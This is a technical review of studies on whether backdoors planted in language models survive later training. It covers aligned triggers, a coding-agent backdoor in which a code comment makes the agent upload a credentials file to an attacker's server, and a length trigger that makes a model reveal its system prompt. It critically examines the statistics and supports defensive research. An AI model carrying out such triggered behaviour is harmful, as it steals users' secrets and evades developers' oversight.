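Failure in only one direction is much weaker evidence. On the Twitter data, the version of UOR without the word search controlled 99.3% of triggered inputs but never reached one of the two labels. The same method reached all four labels on AG News, where it had six triggers instead of three. Publishing the flip rate towards each label separately would reveal such cases with almost no extra work.

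## Persistence through several stages of training

In the 2020 experiments, the user trained BERT only once, on one labelled dataset. A developer who adapts a downloaded model today may train it several times for different purposes. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, and put it through more pretraining, a short phase of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

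Four practices are common now that the 2020 test didn't include:

- In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on a broad mix of requests and good answers.
- In continual fine-tuning, the developer trains it on several tasks in turn.
- With replay, the developer mixes some old examples into the new data so that the model keeps its earlier skills.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely.

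### Instruction tuning

*BadEdit* (2024) contains an early test of instruction tuning. Its attacker edits a few layers of a finished model directly, using only 15 example texts, so that the rare word "tq" changes the output. The models were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model completes a sentence about a person's mother tongue, and the attacker wants "Hungarian". In another, it gives an opinion on a topic, and the attacker wants a negative one. The user then trains the model on Stanford Alpaca, a clean set of instructions and answers. The attack success rates (ASR), in percent, were:

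| Model | Task | Clean model, after tuning | BadNet, before and after | Edited model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Mother tongue | 0.1 | 66.6 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 99.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Opinion | 7.5 | 98.1 → 14.4 | 96.4 → 82.5 |
| GPT-J | Mother tongue | 0.0 | 41.8 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
| GPT-J | Opinion | 4.4 | 95.5 → 11.5 | 96.9 → 84.4 |

An attacker can therefore make a model produce a chosen word or attitude in generated text, even after clean instruction tuning. The comparison with BadNet is less informative, because BadNet also had only 15 examples and badly damaged the models. On SST-2, it left GPT2-XL with 50.9% accuracy, the score for always answering "positive".

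### Clean sentiment data, then mathematics and code

Jing Cui, Yufei Han and colleagues tested a longer sequence in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. To plant the backdoor, they trained each model on SST-2 sentences to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever the trigger followed the sentence. To simulate a user's later training, they fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean SST-2 examples, then on 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 467 short programming tasks from MBPP.

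They compared three ways of choosing the trigger. BadNet uses a fixed string of rare tokens. A "loss-optimised" trigger consists of tokens that already push the model towards the refusal. An "aligned" trigger consists of tokens for which learning the backdoor and learning clean sentiment classification change the model in similar directions. The ASRs, in percent, were:

| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and code |
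|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | BadNet | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Loss-optimised | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen 1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Loss-optimised | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA 1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA 1B | Loss-optimised | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA 1B | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 |

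Cui, Han and colleagues don't report a baseline refusal rate, but it is probably close to zero, because a clean model would hardly ever refuse to classify a film review. Every rate they report is a whole-number percentage, which suggests that they used 100 test inputs. If so, a reported rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 96.4%, and a reported rate of 0% with a true rate as high as 3.6%.

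The loss-optimised trigger is the best comparison for the aligned one. Both worked perfectly on every model at release, so testing only at that stage would not have distinguished them. Only the aligned trigger survived later training, which means that persistence depends heavily on what the attacker optimises the trigger for, not just on whether it is optimised.

These results also show that measuring a backdoor after only one stage can be misleading. On the 0.5B model, the loss-optimised backdoor's ASR fell nine points after training on clean sentiment data and another 76 after training on mathematics and code. On the 1.5B model, clean sentiment data nearly erased the backdoor, but its ASR then rose from 4% to 17%. The rise is about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. At least in this run, a low ASR after the first stage did not mean that the backdoor would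 stay weak.

Cui, Han and colleagues conclude that trigger optimisation becomes more necessary as models grow, but their evidence is thin. The largest model is only three times the size of the smallest, and the trigger had 3 tokens on the 0.5B model, 10 on the 1.5B model and 15 on the 1B model. BadNet's backdoor was also weak on the 1.5B model, at 46%, before the user did anything.

The clean sentiment stage was also short. It used three passes over 5,000 examples, for a total of 15,000, whereas the 2020 RIPPLES experiment used three passes over the whole SST-2 training set, for a total of about 202,000. The aligned trigger has therefore survived a more varied sequence of training stages than RIPPLES did, but with far less training on the task the attacker had poisoned.

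### Replay and lost performance

The 1.5B model went through several versions of the sequence. This table gives the final results for the aligned trigger, in percent, with a clean model for comparison:

| User's training | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, usual order | not reported | 93.6 | 58.9 | 46.0 |
| Usual order, with SST-2 replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
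| Usual order, no replay | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Usual order, some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics and code first, then SST-2 | 98 | 93.8 | 58.2 | 45.0 |

For replay, the user added 2,000 clean SST-2 examples to the mathematics and code. The ASR was 100% with replay and 67% without, although more clean sentiment data might be expected to weaken a sentiment backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues argue that anything that preserves the model's skill at the attacker's task also preserves the backdoor. That fits how they built the trigger, since learning clean sentiment classification should also reinforce the refusal. They report a run without replay only for this trigger on this model, so it isn't clear that replay would protect an ordinary backdoor.

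Freezing some of the weights also kept the ASR at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, so a developer who wanted a programming model wouldn't accept it.

The run with replay, which produced the 100% figure in the paper's main results, contradicts the paper's claim that the attack preserves performance on clean inputs. In that run, the backdoored model scored 41.0% on GSM8K, 17.9 points below the clean model, and lost 5.9 points on SST-2. The other backdoored 1.5B models scored between 54% and 55% on GSM8K, so the fine-tuning sequence alone doesn't explain the drop.

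The aligned models may have been tested on only 100 GSM8K problems, though, rather than the standard test set of 1,319. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 comes to 41.00%, or to the 35.00% and 13.00% reported for the aligned trigger on the other two models, while the clean models' scores fit the full test set. With 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 41.0% would run from about 31% to 51%, so the loss would still be real, but its size would be uncertain.

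The last row of the table supports the claim better. When the user trained on mathematics and code first and on clean SST-2 second, the ASR was 98% and all three accuracies were within about a point of the clean model's. So the attack can apparently preserve performance, but it didn't in the run that the paper features.

In another test, the user fine-tuned a poisoned model on the five-label SST-5, and the ASR stayed at 100%. The larger label set doesn't make this attack harder, because the attacker wants a refusal rather than a particular label. SST-5 also uses the same kind of film-review sentences as SST-2. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a trigger could still force "very positive" after fine-tuning on SST-5.

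### Is BadEdit's 50% a backdoor?

Cui, Han and colleagues also tested BadEdit and report persistence of about 100% on the two larger models. They define persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release, a ratio that can reward a backdoor that never worked. The rates behind it, in percent, were:

| Model | ASR at release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
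| Qwen 0.5B | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| LLaMA 1B | 49 | 53 | 55 |

(The ratios for LLaMA are really 108% and 112%, but the paper prints both as 100%.)

For BadEdit, the paper followed the original method, in which the attacker wants the model to answer "negative" on SST-2. The paper doesn't say which sentences it counted when measuring the attack success rate, and it gives no rate for a clean model. The development set is 49.1% negative, so if the trigger was inserted into all sentences and every "negative" answer counted as a success, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would score about 49%. If only positive sentences were used, it would score a few percent, and a score of 50% would mean that the backdoor worked about half the time.

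The base-rate explanation seems more likely. Eight of the nine rates lie between 48% and 55%, and there is little reason to expect a half-working backdoor to produce rates in that range in three different models. The exception, 69%, comes from a model that the edit had damaged, leaving it with an accuracy of 70.2%. A classifier that gave "negative" too often could produce both the high rate and the low accuracy. After clean fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to 90.3%, the rate fell to 48%, as expected of a repaired classifier.

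The original results are different. *BadEdit* reports attack success rates (ASRs) below 0.5% for clean models on SST-2, so it evidently excluded sentences that a clean model would classify as negative anyway. Its edited models still had ASRs of 100% for GPT2-XL and 89.3% for GPT-J after fine-tuning on the whole clean training set.

There is one good argument that the backdoor was partly working. *BadEdit* found that its attack depended on the wording of the answers. When the user's prompt had "Bad" in place of "Negative", the zero-shot ASR fell to 61% on GPT2-XL and 58% on GPT-J. A mismatch between the attacker's format and the user's could have had a similar effect in the later experiments. Running a clean model on the same triggered inputs would show whether the backdoor was partly working.

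### Coding agents and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models that read files and run commands to fix software. The agents used Qwen coding models with 3, 7 or 30 billion parameters. The trigger is a particular comment in the code or task description. The attacker wants an agent that reads this comment to run a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server.

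1. The attacker trains the backdoor into the model, which then has an ASR of 100%.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model for 3,000 updates on records of agents solving software problems.
3. The developer runs 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other software problems. A solved problem earns full reward, and an unsuccessful attempt earns part of it if the proposed fix resembles the correct one.

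The researchers also tested a refined version of each model. Before release, its attacker gives the backdoored model a further round of training to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with ordinary fine-tuning. This attacker doesn't have the developer's data and works from similar records of other problems. The table gives ASRs in percent on 100 test cases, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

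| Model | Version | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8 (4–15) | 7 (3–14) |
| 3B | Refined | 21 (13–30) | 22 (14–31) |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20 (13–29) | 20 (13–29) |
| 7B | Refined | 74 (64–82) | 76 (66–84) |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7 (3–14) | 8 (4–15) |
| 30B | Refined | 37 (28–47) | 36 (27–46) |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor at every model size. The remaining effect is probably real, even at 7%, because a clean agent would not be expected to send credentials to that address. The refined backdoors survived fine-tuning much better, and their advantage over the ordinary one on the 7B and 30B models is far too large to be due to chance.

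Reinforcement learning changed no rate in the table by more than two points, but the backdoor may have survived because this stage hardly changed the model. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate for fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many updates, so the weights could move about 2,000 times less in total. The 7B model with the ordinary backdoor solved 20 of 300 benchmark problems before this stage and 27 after it, a difference that chance could explain.

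Zhan and colleagues mention two earlier studies with similar results. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a backdoor that made a model write insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning for safety. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the ASR hardly changed while the agents got better at their tasks. Because the agents improved, weak training alone is a less likely explanation for the backdoor's survival.

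### The rise from 6% to 12%

The tests above placed the trigger at random. When the trigger was instead at the first possible point in the interaction, the ordinary 30B backdoor rose from 6% before reinforcement learning to 12% after it. Zhan and colleagues cite this as a sign that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor.

With 100 cases, the confidence intervals are 2% to 13% for the 6% rate and 6% to 20% for the 12% rate. Treated as independent samples, the rates differ by 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of any change. A paired comparison would be more sensitive because the test cases were the same both times, but the paper doesn't report how many successes overlapped. If all six original successes remained and six new ones appeared, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.03, the lowest possible for these rates. If one of the original successes disappeared,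 the p-value would be 0.07.

This was also one of twelve before-and-after comparisons in the main results, and one p-value of 0.03 among twelve is unsurprising. The refined 7B version rose from 34% to 42% in the same setting, which is also within sampling error, and the refined 30B version fell by one percentage point.

An appendix reports a more convincing increase. With an earlier division of the data, the rate for the ordinary 7B backdoor rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger came first. That is 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, although it is also one of many comparisons. The researchers say it is unresolved whether these increases are reproducible. Repeating the reinforcement learning stage several times would be more useful than adding test cases, since it would show how much the rate varies between runs.

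### Data, false triggers and task performance

Fine-tuning also gave very different results on the two divisions of the data, although the developer's procedure and settings were the same. With the earlier division, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 49% on the 3B model and 40% on the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main results. The earlier division allowed some overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's, but the data used to insert the backdoor shared only two full records with the developer's. The cause could be overlap in the underlying software problems or ordinary variation between runs. The 3B result differed by 41 points between the two divisions, far more than it changed with reinforcement learning.

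Zhan and colleagues also adapted the aligned trigger to coding agents and tested it using the earlier division. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger and 80% for the refined model. The gap between the aligned and ordinary triggers is 1.7 standard errors, so it isn't clear that alignment helped. The aligned trigger's near-perfect survival on small models trained on SST-2 evidently doesn't carry over to every setting.

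Training on new data seems to remove more of the backdoor than repeating old data. When the developer continued training the ordinary 7B model on the original 5,000 records for another 3,100 updates, the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Training a model saved near the end of that run on new records for 3,100 updates lowered the ASR to 2%. In a comparison run on the old records, the ASR stayed at 16%, but that run lasted only 800 updates. The new records also came from failed attempts, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop. The researchers didn't check whether the agent still worked properly afterwards.

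The false-trigger rate here is the no-trigger rate, measured on the same cases with the comment removed. It was 0 in 100 throughout reinforcement learning, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. That limit is loose for an agent, because each case tests a single response, while the benchmark allows up to 75 steps per problem. A rate of 0.1% per step would produce a false trigger in about 7% of 75-step runs. The refined 7B model's backdoor also fired on 5% of clean cases at release, so a developer who watched the model's commands before fine-tuning might have noticed the backdoor.

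A developer could have noticed a problem with the 30B model much more simply, from its benchmark score. The clean version solved 101 of 300 problems, and the backdoored version solved 20. Neither later stage restored the lost performance. Zhan and colleagues say that refinement keeps performance comparable with that of the ordinary backdoored model. No clean model went through the developer's two stages, so the backdoor's effect on performance at the end of the pipeline is unknown.

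### A trigger made of length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use input length as the trigger. Once the input exceeds a fixed number of tokens, the model prints its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions. They planted this behaviour using a dataset of programming instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort AG News stories by topic.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from clean weights, so a user would not notice the difference. A clean news classifier doesn't print its instructions, so the 25% that a four-label classifier might score by chance is not a baseline for the ASR.

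This may be a stricter test than the usual one with a rare trigger word, because news data contains long inputs. The backdoor was triggered by inputs longer than 64 tokens, and some of the articles, together with the surrounding prompt, probably exceeded that length. If so, the user was training the model to answer correctly when the trigger was present, and the backdoor still partly survived. The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary users would also trigger the backdoor.

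### What the pipeline explains

It is tempting to set RIPPLES's 100% on BERT beside the 20% for the 7B coding agent and conclude that modern pipelines are better at removing backdoors. The comparison can't support that, because almost everything else differs too:

| Study | Model | Trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | BERT | One nonsense word per short sentence | The other of two labels |
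| Cui, Han and colleagues | Small general language models | 3 to 15 tokens after the text | A refusal |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding models | A comment in code | One exact command |
| Wen and colleagues | General language models | Length | The system prompt |

The last column alone could account for a large difference. A BERT classifier counts as flipped as soon as its output crosses the midpoint between two labels. The coding agent has to produce the right command, file and address, and an upload to a misspelt address counts as a failure. Partial damage to a backdoor will therefore often lower the agent's ASR more than the classifier's.

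Comparisons within one study are safer. The effect of replay on the 1.5B model can be attributed to the pipeline, because the model, trigger and target stayed the same. The further loss that mathematics and code caused on the 0.5B model can also be attributed to the pipeline. Both comparisons rest on single runs. The comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. The model and the attack stayed the same, but the learning rate and the number of updates changed along with the kind of training.

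None of these studies compared a single clean stage with several while keeping the model, the label-based backdoor and the total number of updates the same. That comparison would be a fairer test of the pipeline.

### Moderation and spam models

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that plants a backdoor in a current moderation or spam model and then trains it on clean data in several stages. The evidence on persistence in these tasks, where attackers have the clearest motive, therefore still comes mostly from the OffensEval, Enron and Lingspam datasets.

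The closest recent evidence is on sentiment and news topics. *BadEdit* shows that a backdoor in a generative model can force a chosen label after clean fine-tuning, with ASRs on AG News of 99.9% for GPT2-XL and 85.1% for GPT-J. A moderation model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" works in a similar way, so the same kind of attack might work on it. But the trigger would have to override strong signs of abuse or spam in the message. The 2020 attack had the most trouble with this, and film reviews and news stories don't test it.

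Defences that look for the backdoor while the model is in use can also flag clean inputs, which would be a bigger problem for a filter. Cui, Han and colleagues tried a detector called BadActs on their poisoned 1.5B model, and it caught 99% of triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if one message in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 99 of every 100 flagged messages would be clean, and a mail provider would have to hold back or recheck a tenth of its ordinary mail.
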